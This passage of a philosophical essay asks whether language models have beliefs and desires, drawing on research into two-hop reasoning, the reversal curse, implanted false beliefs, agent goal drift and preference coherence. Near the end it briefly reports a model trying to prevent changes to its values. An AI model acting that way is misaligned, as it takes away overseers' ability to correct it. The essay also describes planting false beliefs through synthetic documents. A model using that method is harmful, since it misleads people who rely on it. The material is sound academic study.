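A single memorized link from the question to "Austin" can't explain that answer. The text still mentioned Dallas and nothing in California, so damaging such a link should have made the model answer "Austin" less often or produce nonsense, not name the capital of the substituted state. The model must have stored California's capital separately, and whatever mechanism takes it from Texas to Austin must also work from California to Sacramento.

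Two links would explain the result only if the output of the first is an input to the second. A simple form of inference may consist of just that. Papineau's apple-shaking animal couldn't connect its two dispositions this way. The rat that pulls a cord and then presses a lever needs a visible light to connect the two acts, while the model connects its two steps through Texas, which doesn't appear in the text. The second step also has two inputs that can change separately, the state and the request for a capital. The model's information therefore has more structure than the restaurant's number 142, in which no part stands for beef.

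The experiment leaves much unexplained. Besides the route through Texas, the model had a direct route from Dallas to Austin. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from the successes. The method also treats as fixed which earlier words the model draws information from at each point, so it doesn't explain how the model comes to treat Dallas as a clue to a state.

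The words "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin" also often appear together in print, so the model may have been trained on this particular combination many times. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, illustrate the problem by asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might output "the United States" only because her name often appears near those words in its training text. Their test leaves out questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

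Evans would also ask whether the model can use its representation of Texas for anything besides naming a capital. Anthropic's July 2026 paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a way to find, for each word, the internal pattern that on average makes a model more likely to say that word, immediately or later. Only a few of these patterns are strongly active at a time. According to Anthropic, once the pattern for "France" is active, the model can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the researchers kept the model from using these patterns, it still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but struggled with more complex reasoning.

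The researchers looked for patterns that the model could put into words and found that it could also use them widely in reasoning, so the patterns have something like both of Stich's marks of belief. The technique is approximate, and its basic form misses ideas that take more than one token to express. But the results suggest that the model, like Stich's English speaker, has some information that it can use widely and much more that it can't.

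### Facts that run in one direction

Once "France" is active, the model can use it in many ways. But a fact stored in the weights first has to become active, and in *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a surprising limit on when this happens. They trained GPT-3 on invented facts, each worded in 30 different ways. When the training sentences put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne," the model could name the person from the description 96.7 percent of the time. When they put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time,'" the model could never name the person from the description, and it gave the right name no higher a probability than a random one.

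"The Reversal Curse" reports a similar pattern with real people. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but given the parent, it could name the celebrity only 33 percent of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother, but not Tom Cruise as Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to give out information about private individuals, which would explain part of the gap, but models without such training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

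We would expect this from a learned link, because training on the name first strengthens the step from the name to the description but not the step back. People also find some things easier to recall in one order, such as the alphabet, but anyone who believes that Barrington directed a film can normally say who directed it. The models had trouble only with facts stored in their weights. They could reverse a sentence when it was in the prompt, so they weren't simply bad at logic.

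Researchers soon found remedies. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with the names left intact. The models did far better on reversed questions. Another remedy is to hide words anywhere in a sentence and train the model to fill them in. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that ordinary training still led to almost no correct reversals, while two versions of the hidden-word method reached 86 and 45 percent on invented celebrities. The score fell to zero if the training never required the model to supply the name.

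Coda-Forno and colleagues then compared the models' internal activity for a fact and for its reverse, and found that the two were far apart. With one of the methods, a probe couldn't distinguish the relation between a fact and its reverse from the relation between two unrelated facts. They conclude that the models probably store the two directions as separate entries, although they looked only for fairly simple relations between them. If so, the remedies work by adding a second link. As with the animal that had learned a hundred links for its ten foods and ten aims, the model could then behave just as a belief would make it behave, without the behavior coming from one state.

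### Two facts from two documents

In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), Balesni, Korbak and Evans tested whether language models could combine two facts. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then asked where Russ's spouse was born, which researchers call a two-hop question. For 450 other couples, the training included both the separate facts and the answers to the two-hop questions, which gave the models plenty of examples of combining facts.

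The models had learned the separate facts almost perfectly. They usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step, but did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

One possible reason is that a network works through its layers in order. If it stores Hay's birthplace in an early layer and Russ's marriage in a later one, it has already passed the birthplace by the time it gets to Hay. Balesni and colleagues therefore trained a model to store the marriages in its first layers and the birthplaces in later ones, but it still failed to combine the facts. They suggest instead that the model learned to produce "Hay" as an output from the first fact, and to respond to "Hay" as an input from the second. The internal state that leads to the output may not work as an input for the rest of the network. This would explain why writing helps, because what the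 model writes becomes part of its input. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites related earlier findings that models often retrieve the middle item correctly but then fail to use it in later layers.

If this suggestion is right, the stored marriage is more like a trained response than a premise. But the same models didn't always fail. They could often combine the two facts if both had appeared in the same training document or were in the prompt. A model could also combine one invented fact with one it already knew. After learning that a fictional woman's favorite programming language was Scala, it could sometimes say who created her favorite language. It knew over 99 percent of the invented facts in this experiment and about 65 percent of the real ones, so if it had always combined the facts it knew, it would have answered roughly

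0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64 percent

of the questions correctly. It answered about 20 percent, or a little under a third of that. Nobody could have written about the fictional woman's favorite language before, so the model can't have memorized these answers.

Perhaps the model could use Scala as a middle step because Scala had appeared in many contexts in its earlier training, whereas Hay had appeared only in the experiment. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (Karmim, Martí and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this idea. The researchers trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models correctly answered 97 percent of questions about single facts but only about 1 percent of two-hop questions. The researchers then added sentences that combined facts about some of the people. With the best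 mixture of sentences, a model correctly answered 76 percent of two-hop questions about people in this group who had been left out of its question-answering training. It still answered only 1 percent correctly for people who had appeared only in separate biographies.

This is close to Evans's test with the sixth name, and the models failed it. They had thousands of examples of how to combine facts, but couldn't combine facts about a new person. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the extra sentences taught the models associations with particular people, not a general way of combining facts. In terms of the earlier calculation, the models seem to have learned more of the hundred links but not the twenty-one parts.

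The largest of these models had 774 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that silent two-hop reasoning about people's birth years began to appear only in its largest models, which had 8 billion weights and were trained on a trillion tokens. Even those models lost most of their advantage over guessing when the prompt contained 500 tokens of background text.

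The leading models are much better at combining facts. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, asked models questions such as which element's atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A model is unlikely to have learned this from texts that mention both Tesla and radon. Without writing anything out, GPT-4 answered only 9.7 percent of the two-step questions correctly, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro answered 60 percent correctly. Gemini 3 Pro also answered 34 percent of the three-step questions correctly, but no model did much better than chance on questions with four steps.

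Greenblatt also looked at the researcher Leo Gao's January 2023 prediction that models would continue to struggle with such questions. One of Gao's test questions was the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died, which is 92 + 76 = 168. Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got it right on all 128 attempts. There is a small chance that Gemini did some hidden written reasoning, because its users can't switch this off and Greenblatt had to find a way around it. But Claude models, which didn't have this problem, also did much better than GPT-4.

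Gemini scored 60 percent when the prompt included the numbers from 1 to 300 after the question, and 46 percent without them. The numbers contain no useful information, but they give the network more positions at which to compute, much as standing still gave the Sokoban network more time to plan.

So the failures of 2023 and 2024 were not a permanent limit on language models, though they probably reflect how these models store facts. We don't know exactly how the models succeed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) points out that a model might take one step at a time, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to do with Dallas, or encode a combined relation, such as "birthplace of the spouse of," and apply it in a single step.

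### Silent reasoning and written reasoning

All these failures involve inference within a single pass, in which the network runs through its layers once to produce a token. When a model can write out its reasoning, it makes many passes, and each can use everything written so far. Language models now write long mathematical proofs that computers have checked, so they can clearly reason in writing. It is still uncertain how freely they can use the information in their weights when they do so.

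Needing to write things down doesn't by itself count against belief. Someone who can multiply large numbers only on paper still knows the multiplication table and uses it at every step. Stich's English speaker can't state the rule of grammar and so can't write it down as a premise, but the model that had learned about Russ and Hay could state both facts and, once it had, could combine them.

Writing out intermediate steps also has limits. A model that has learned only that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer can't directly write down who her son is. It might find him by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother, but only if it tried that approach. A person who knew the fact normally wouldn't need to search.

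The best evidence that models can use one piece of information in many ways comes from *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave a language model false beliefs, or something like them, and looked at how far the effects spread. One false claim was that cakes are usually baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. The researchers had another model write 40,000 varied documents, such as news articles and textbooks, set in a world where the claim was true. They then trained the first model on these documents along with ordinary web text.

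The researchers then gave the model tasks that didn't mention the false fact, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. For most of the facts, the model's answers usually fitted the false version. The model also tended to defend the false facts when another model argued against them. A different method, which edits the weights associated with particular statements, often taught the model one consequence of a fact but not the others.

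The model used its information about cakes for several purposes, as the person in Evans's example can use a belief about poison, and its training had not rewarded any of those uses separately. The answers were long enough for the model to do some of its reasoning in writing, so they don't show how much it could have done without writing it out.

Claims that contradicted basic science were more fragile. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used the law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when the researchers asked it to find mistakes in a text that stated it. It would be odd to say without qualification that this model believed the law, or that it didn't. Training on many rewordings of the same description also produced less general effects than training on varied documents, which may partly explain why the models that had learned of Russ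 and Hay's marriage could make so little use of it.

### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four standards that a language model's internal state should meet to count as belief-like. The state they have in mind marks sentences as true or false and helps determine what the model writes. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

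The first is accuracy. On subjects the model should know about, the state should mark most truths as true (Paris is the capital of France) and most falsehoods as false (penguins can fly). Accuracy is not enough, because the state could be tracking another property that often accompanies truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that seemed to detect a model's beliefs with over 80 percent accuracy on common facts. When they added sentences containing "not," such as "Paris is not the capital of France," accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 percent. The probes had apparently found a property that accompanied truth in the original sentences, just as looking like a monarch butterfly accompanied tasting bad.

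Coherence requires the marks to fit together. If the state marks "Paris is in France" and "Proust was a French author" as true, it should also mark the two joined by "and" as true, in either order. It should give "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same mark. Uniformity requires the model to mark truth in the same way on different subjects, such as the locations of cities and the sizes of numbers. A 2023 study by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found some evidence against uniformity, as the pattern for truth seemed to differ even between positive and negative statements about cities.

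The last standard, use, is that the model must rely on the state as one relies on a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model advising someone going out in the rain who could take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Suppose researchers change the internal mark on "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true to false. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably using the mark. But use is generally hard to test, because how a model uses a belief depends on what it is trying to do. True beliefs help both someone who wants to tell the truth and someone who wants to deceive, but the two will say different things.

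A recruited indicator, such as AlexNet's panda pattern, easily meets the standard of accuracy. It also has a use, but not the kind in the umbrella example, where information about umbrellas leads to a recommendation only when combined with the rain and the wish to stay dry. That kind of use requires an inferential role. Coherence requires one too, because a system can't treat "*P* and *Q*" correctly unless how it treats the whole depends on how it treats the parts. AlexNet has nothing that represents "there is no panda" or "there is a panda and a bicycle" as a combination of simpler thoughts.

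Recruitment, however, gives us no reason to expect uniformity, since each indicator could have its own format and still control its own movement. A common format would make it easier for one reasoning process to work with every belief, but it doesn't seem necessary. If people's brains turned out to store beliefs about cities and numbers differently, we wouldn't conclude that people had no beliefs about one of them. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves describe uniformity as a practical requirement that makes beliefs easier for researchers to find, and it seems best to treat it only as that.

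Language models do much better than AlexNet by the other three standards, though unevenly. The California experiment and the false facts about cakes are good evidence of use. The reversal curse suggests a lack of coherence, at least for facts that appear in only one order in the training data.

### Keeping a log of thoughts

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) proposes the more ambitious project of building a system that would keep a running log of another system's propositional attitudes. These are states such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is the case. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, the judgment that a certain queen move would win, and the goal of making that move.

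Chalmers argues that a list of active concepts would not be enough to identify a system's beliefs or desires. If "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system might be representing that it should kill humans or that it should not. Even a complete thought could be a belief, a goal or only a supposition. In the Dallas experiment, researchers identified features for Dallas, Texas and capitals, but the same features might well be active in a model reading a story in which Dallas had left Texas. Chalmers mentions work by Jiahai Feng and colleagues that also recovers how concepts are combined. Their probes find the names and countries in a short text and then match them, for instance to show that Greg lives in Italy, but they work only for a few kinds of statement chosen in advance.

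Chalmers also distinguishes standing beliefs, such as a sleeping person's belief that Paris is the capital of France, from active judgments. In a network, Chalmers locates standing beliefs in the weights and active judgments in the activity. This distinction helps make sense of the mixed results with language models. A fact in the prompt is already active, so the model can usually reverse it or combine it with another. A fact in the weights has to become active at the right moment and in a form that later steps can use. The models in the experiments with invented people failed at this step.

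Chalmers says that theories of what a state represents usually appeal to information (what the state correlates with) or to use (what it goes on to do). His examples of information-based theories include Dretske's early work. Researchers call certain features "Texas" features because of the texts that activate them, which is evidence about information. Substituting California gave evidence about use. Neither kind of evidence is sufficient alone, but together they make a strong case that the features represent Texas.

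To avoid arguments about whether machines have minds, Chalmers allows for generalized attitudes that even a thermostat could have, such as representing that the temperature is 60 degrees and aiming at 70. An entry in the log therefore wouldn't show whether a system had anything more than an indicator-response mapping. It would help if the log also recorded reasons, as Chalmers proposes, by showing which attitudes led to which others. A thermostat's log would only repeat the same step, while a language model's might show one stored fact contributing to many different conclusions.

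No current method can produce such a log. Chalmers points out that models' descriptions of their own reasoning are often inaccurate. When a model succeeds only if it writes out a step, as with Russ and Hay, the written step clearly contributes to the answer, but in other cases the writing may leave out what determined the answer. Probes are better suited to beliefs than to goals. Researchers can train a probe for truth because they already know which of their sentences are true. To train one for goals in the same way, they would need to know beforehand what the model's goals were.

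## A language agent finding its way through a grid

One way around this problem is to give a model a goal and study how the model pursues it. A language agent is a language model set up to act over many steps, often with tools and a written memory. If researchers ask the agent to reach a place, they know what its goal is supposed to be. They can then study whether the goal works together with what the agent knows, as Fred's desire for a beer works with his belief about the fridge.

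Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, did this with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small model from OpenAI. They wrote each grid as text, with symbols for walls, open squares, the goal and the agent, and asked the model to move the agent to the goal in as few steps as possible. Before each step, the model reasoned briefly in writing, then chose up, down, left or right. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and from open rooms to dense mazes.

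Every step the agent took in open rooms was on a shortest route, compared with 67 percent of its steps in the densest mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, so the agent wasn't relying on a trick such as usually going right.

### The agent's map

Arghal and colleagues trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's activity just before it began to reason. The best probe correctly identified up to 76 percent of squares. It was poor at finding walls, and it tended to mark several squares around the goal as the goal. But even on the largest grids, its best guess of the goal's location was less than two squares off on average.

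This probe's results are weaker evidence than those from the much simpler probes Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban network, because it had a hidden layer of 1,024 units and could do more of the computation itself. A simpler probe got only 39 percent of squares right.

If the map is what the agent believes about the grid, some of its wrong steps should be reasonable given the map, just as Fred can want a beer and look for it in the wrong room. On average, 58 percent of the agent's wrong steps would have been right if the probe's map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid and not from a failure to pursue the goal. This may be true, but in open areas two of the four directions often lead toward the goal, so even a random wrong step would often be right on a slightly different map. The real grid also predicted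 the agent's steps at least as well as the probe's map did at every grid size.

Another probe tested for a plan by predicting the model's next steps. It predicted the next step correctly 66 percent of the time after the model had reasoned, compared with 42 percent before. It predicted all of the first five steps only about 7 percent of the time. Guessing each step at random would succeed 0.1 percent of the time, but routes often run straight for several squares, so a guess that took this into account would do better.

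The researchers also tried to change the agent's next step by replacing some of its internal activity with activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing activity in a single layer never changed the step in 456 attempts. Replacing it in every layer always did, but that is close to showing the model a different grid. The agent clearly uses information about the grid, since it usually reaches the goal, but nobody has shown that it uses the map the probes found.

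### A key with no door

In some grids, a locked door blocked the way to the goal. The agent fetched a key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 runs. It acted as if it wanted the key in order to reach the goal, which would be an instrumental desire of the kind the lever-pressing rat seemed to lack. But the researchers had explained in the prompt that it must pick up the key before it could open the door, so it didn't have to work out the means for itself. It still had to apply this general rule to layouts it had never seen, which it couldn't have done with only a link from one cue to one movement.

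Arghal and colleagues then removed the door and left the key. The agent could see the whole grid and had been asked to take as few steps as possible, so it had no reason to go near the key. It still picked up the key in 17 percent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted steps were toward the key. In a third kind of grid, two routes to the goal were equally short and the key lay on one of them. The agent picked up the key in 67 percent of runs and reached the goal 71 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent when there was no key.

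The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. If so, the useless key is a better test than the locked door. Both the association and a desire to reach the goal would lead the agent to a key that opens a locked door, but only the association would lead it to a key when there is no door. The agent's detours to the useless key therefore seem to result from the association.

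They were a small part of what it did, however. The agent left the useless key alone in 83 percent of runs, and about 97 percent of its steps were on a shortest route. Steps wasted on the key therefore made up roughly

0.028 × 0.75 ≈ 2 percent

of the total, and some of those would have gone toward the key by chance. The stated goal explains most of the agent's behavior, and a trained association may explain some of the rest, much as a rat may press a lever for the food on one occasion and from habit on another.

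The association may also have come from the prompt rather than from training. The prompt for these grids stressed the importance of picking up the key, and the agent may have misapplied this advice where there was no door. Researchers could check this by leaving the advice out. Picking up the key is less puzzling in the grid with two routes, where it had no downside and a person might have done the same just in case.

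### How hard a model tries

Someone who wants a thing usually makes an effort to get it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal." This separates trying from succeeding, because a weak model might do its best and still fail. They measure it by comparing a model's score with the score it would get by choosing at random and the score it would get by using its abilities fully:

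goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full ability − random)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could from two blocks, choosing from three, four or five. The blocks were between 5 and 10 centimeters tall. The model could measure each block any number of times, but single measurements were typically off by about 10 percent. The researchers also had the model estimate the height of one block as a separate task, then simulated the towers it would build with that accuracy. Suppose random towers average 15 centimeters, a model using its full ability would average 17, and its actual towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is then (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

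Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in the spring of 2025, and most scored below 1 on this task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model measured each block fewer times when it had to build a tower than when it only had to estimate a height. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but went ahead after measuring each one once. When the researchers urged Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it," it did somewhat better but still performed well below its abilities.

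One explanation is that the models had other aims. Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained them to keep their answers short, which would compete with careful measuring, as a person's wish to save energy competes with their other goals. Another is that the models wanted nothing and measured about as often as the people in their training text would have. Both explanations are consistent with the score, which measures how much of its ability a model uses but not the reason. The score does seem to measure something stable, since the models ranked in roughly the same order on four different tasks.

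### Profit as a means

An agent should also stick to its goal and stop pursuing a means once it has served its purpose. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested both by having four models manage a fictional investment fund. In some runs the goal was to minimize the carbon emissions of the companies in the fund. The agent then received emails and news articles that favored profit, though none told it to change its goal. Other runs reversed the two aims.

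The researchers measured goal drift by how much less of its budget the agent put into suitable stocks than without such pressure. If the share fell from 80 to 60 percent, the drift was 0.2. Drift was 0.51 to 0.93 for agents with the goal of making a profit and 0.25 to 0.37 for agents with the goal of cutting emissions. Agents drifted much less when the researchers added that the goal they had been given was their one and only goal.

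In another experiment, the agent first had to pursue profit as a means of cutting emissions later. Once the fund reached a certain size, the agent was supposed to switch to low-emission companies and sell the others. Fred wants to go to the kitchen only until he has his beer, and an agent that wanted profit only as a means should likewise have stopped wanting it at this point. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 rounds of seeking profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still invested its budget correctly after 64 rounds, although it sometimes failed to sell all the stocks it no longer needed.

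To find out why agents drifted, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking rounds with meaningless filler of the same length. The agents then drifted much less, so text length wasn't the main cause. When the researchers instead replaced only the agents' own earlier replies with random strings, the agents drifted more as the number of these replies grew. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behavior, though most of the statistical links behind this conclusion were not significant. If the conclusion is right, the agents formed something like a habit during a single run, without any change to their weights.

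*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a similar test in which newer models had to pursue profit for 15 steps and then cut emissions for 10. Some model families switched goals much better than others, and a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons in writing before acting did well.

Training can also make an agent less responsive to its task. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) gave agents in a simulated household a new task partway through an old one. In one case, an agent correctly wrote that its task was to put two cellphones in the safe, but then put the phone it was holding in a drawer, as it would have for the old task. In most settings, agents made this kind of mistake more often later in training.

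### Devaluation for language agents

These experiments give an agent a new task or put pressure on its old one. The devaluation test that psychologists use on rats keeps the task the same and makes the outcome worthless. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a version for artificial agents and asks whether such an agent could help explain compulsive behavior in people, which might come from weak control by goals or from overly strong habits.

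They would first use rewards to train an agent to respond to cues, training one copy briefly and an identical copy for a long time. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent, or by telling the agent that the outcome was now worthless. Finally, they would test the agent without feedback, as in the tests on rats.

The silent method is closer to what Adams and Dickinson did with rats. The agent has to discover that the outcome is worthless and connect this with the action that used to produce it. A learner with only cached values would fail, as long as it didn't perform the action during the separate phase. The agent must also be able to learn during that phase. If its weights were fixed, it would need a record of what had happened, in its prompt or a memory file.

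Telling the agent that a reward is now worthless is simpler, and psychologists have tested people this way. But a language model has read a great deal about people who stop working for worthless things, and it might stop because that text makes stopping the likely continuation. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber use a "told copy," the same model without the training, which reads a description of the training instead. If the told copy behaves the same way, the result doesn't show that training produced anything more than reading would have. Telling is also a problem for studying desire, because telling an agent that a reward is worthless comes close to telling it to stop. An agent that stopped after a silent change would therefore give better evidence that it had been acting for the reward.

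The researchers would also check whether the agent still knew which action earned which outcome, and would try to switch off the part of the network that links cues directly to responses. If a strong habit had been overriding the agent's goals, the agent should then stop working for the worthless outcome. Switching off habits alone may not be possible in a language model, because its habits and goals may not occupy separate parts of the network. Schulz and Scheuber report no results, so for now the experiments with swapped tasks are the closest thing to a devaluation test on language agents.

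### A party in Smallville

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that most leading theories already imply that language agents have beliefs and desires. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident has a file in English containing its background, goals and observations. A language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One resident began with the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited everyone in town, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

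Some theories, such as Robert Stalnaker's, identify beliefs and desires with dispositions to act, as the action-based theory of desire does. The party planner seems to have such dispositions. On other theories, such as Donald Davidson's and Daniel Dennett's, a system has beliefs and desires if we can make good sense of its behavior by treating it as rational. It would be hard to explain all those conversations without mentioning the party. Representational theories also require internal states that have content and cause behavior in roughly the way common sense expects. The sentences in the resident's file have content and affect what the resident does. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that the resident's language of thought is English.

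They allow that theories that require conscious experience might count the resident as at most a borderline believer, and that theories that define belief by how human minds in particular work might exclude it.

The number of theories on their side is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of them require very little. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note that on Stalnaker's theory even a simple reinforcement learner might have beliefs, so meeting that theory's conditions doesn't show that the party planner has more than an indicator-response mapping. The party itself is better evidence, because the resident showed the flexibility that Evans's rat lacked. One goal led the resident to many different acts, and it could have used what it learned about its neighbors for other purposes.

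The representational argument depends on how the model uses the sentences in the file. In *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents* (Jia, 2026), models chose among six actions based on a short record. When Jia replaced the decisive entry in the record with one from a different event, gpt-5.4-mini followed the wrong entry 96 percent of the time. The entries included a code for the action to take, so following them was much like obeying an order. Jia draws no conclusion about whether the models are agents, but the experiment shows that a sentence can have content and control an action without expressing anything the agent wants.

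### Orders and desires

This suggests an objection to the whole argument: a goal in a prompt is an instruction, not a desire. A waiter who brings Fred a beer doesn't want the beer. Similarly, if a resident holds a party because someone wrote in its file that it wants to, perhaps it is only doing as it was told.

The waiter does want something, though, such as to keep the job or please the customer. Fred's order gives the waiter a belief about what Fred would like, and the waiter acts on that belief because of a desire the waiter already had. So if a prompted goal is only an instruction, we still have to explain why the agent carries it out. The agent may have a standing desire to do what people ask, or training may just have linked instructions to the behavior that usually follows them.

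A prompted goal also does much of what a desire does. In the grid, it combined with information about the layout to produce steps that nobody had specified. The researchers could move the goal without changing the walls, or replace the task without changing the rest of the prompt. Aim and information weren't separable like this in the Q-learner, and perhaps not in the Sokoban network either. People get desires from advertisements, so it matters little that the goal came from someone else. The goal also doesn't need to outlast the conversation to resemble a desire, since a desire for a beer may last only a few minutes.

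Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test such cases by comparing the agent with a marionette. However lifelike a marionette is, the explanation of each of its movements involves the puppeteer's thoughts about that movement. For this reason, they deny that puppets and characters in novels have beliefs and desires. The agent in the grid passes the test, because the people who wrote its prompt didn't think about each of its steps.

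The party planner is a harder case. The language model may work out what a person with that background would do next, much as a novelist does with a character. If the model has beliefs about this, the resident's actions depend on someone else's thoughts, and the resident is a marionette after all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could reply that the model isn't someone else, since they compare it to the agent's cerebral cortex. This would be a good reply if each resident had its own model, but GPT-3.5 served the whole town.

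Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also discuss Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to do something and being genuinely attracted to it. Quinn's man who turns on radios is disposed to do so but sees nothing appealing in it. They suggest that a language agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons its way to the action from its basic goals, and not when it acts from habit. By this standard, the agent in the grid was genuinely attracted to the key that opened a door, but not to the useless key if a trained association led it there. But this standard assumes that the agent desires its basic goal, and the objection was that the basic goal is only an instruction. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini doubt that a language model on its own has stable enough desires to count as an agent.

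### Preferences without instructions

If a model has desires of its own, they should show up across many prompts, including prompts that give it no goal. Researchers have looked for such desires by asking models to choose between pairs of outcomes. A model that prefers A to B and B to C should also prefer A to C, and *Utility Engineering* (2025), which tested 23 models, reports that larger models broke this rule less often. The researchers also gave each outcome a number for how much a model seemed to value it, and these numbers predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

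*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports the same trend in 20 models. On one set of choices, based on Quora questions, the correlation between a model's capability and how often its preferences were circular was −0.67. But some weaker models tended to choose whichever option was in a certain position. When the researchers excluded these models, the correlation on a second set of choices was only −0.25 and not statistically significant. The researchers prefer to include them, because a model with circular preferences is incoherent whatever the cause, but including them makes it harder to say what improves with capability. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) takes the stricter view that a choice that flips when the options swap places isn't a preference at all, which seems right.

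Other researchers have found less order in models' preferences. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) describes a test with 100 "ladders," each made of seven outcomes that get steadily better or worse. If the steps are increasing donations to a hospital, a model that compares each one with the same alternative should choose the donation more often as it grows. The models' choices followed this pattern overall, but they often chose a better step less frequently than the worse one next to it. Claude Opus 4.6 put the steps in the right order 98.2 percent of the time when it compared them directly, so confusion about which steps were better doesn't explain these reversals.

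*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every model tested had circular preferences more often than random noise could explain. Several rankings predicted the models' choices better than a single ranking did. This doesn't rule out standing desires, because people also rank options in more than one way. Someone who wants both money and interesting work might rank jobs by salary on Monday and by interest on Tuesday.

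Perfect coherence would not show that a model had desires either. DQN can rank its moves consistently without wanting any particular outcome, and a language model might rank outcomes by repeating what people say they prefer. A desire also has to affect what the model does, so *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) treats robust dispositions to act as a condition for having beliefs and desires. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) compared what models said they preferred with what they did. The two agreed for some models in some conditions, but the models' responses were generally inconsistent when the test changed.

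Better evidence comes from agents that act on something other than the goal they were given. Arike and colleagues found that agents drifted more when an email appealed to helpfulness, honesty or the avoidance of harm than when it bluntly demanded a change. One email argued that the agent could help pension funds by seeking profit. Developers train models to be helpful, and that training seems to have kept influencing the agents after the prompt gave them a different aim. It also influenced them as a desire would, because the email offered a new belief about what would help, and the agent, which already tended to help, acted on it. Arike and colleagues also mention a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which a model sometimes tried to prevent changes to its values without being prompted to.

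A trained response to words like "help" could explain the emails, so a better experiment would avoid such words. Researchers could first find an outcome that a model chooses consistently however they phrase the options. Then, without giving the model a goal, they could let it learn that one of two unfamiliar actions produces that outcome. If the model took that action, they could swap the results of the two actions and let it discover the change. An agent that wanted the outcome would switch to the other action, as Fred would go to the garage if he learned that the beer was there.
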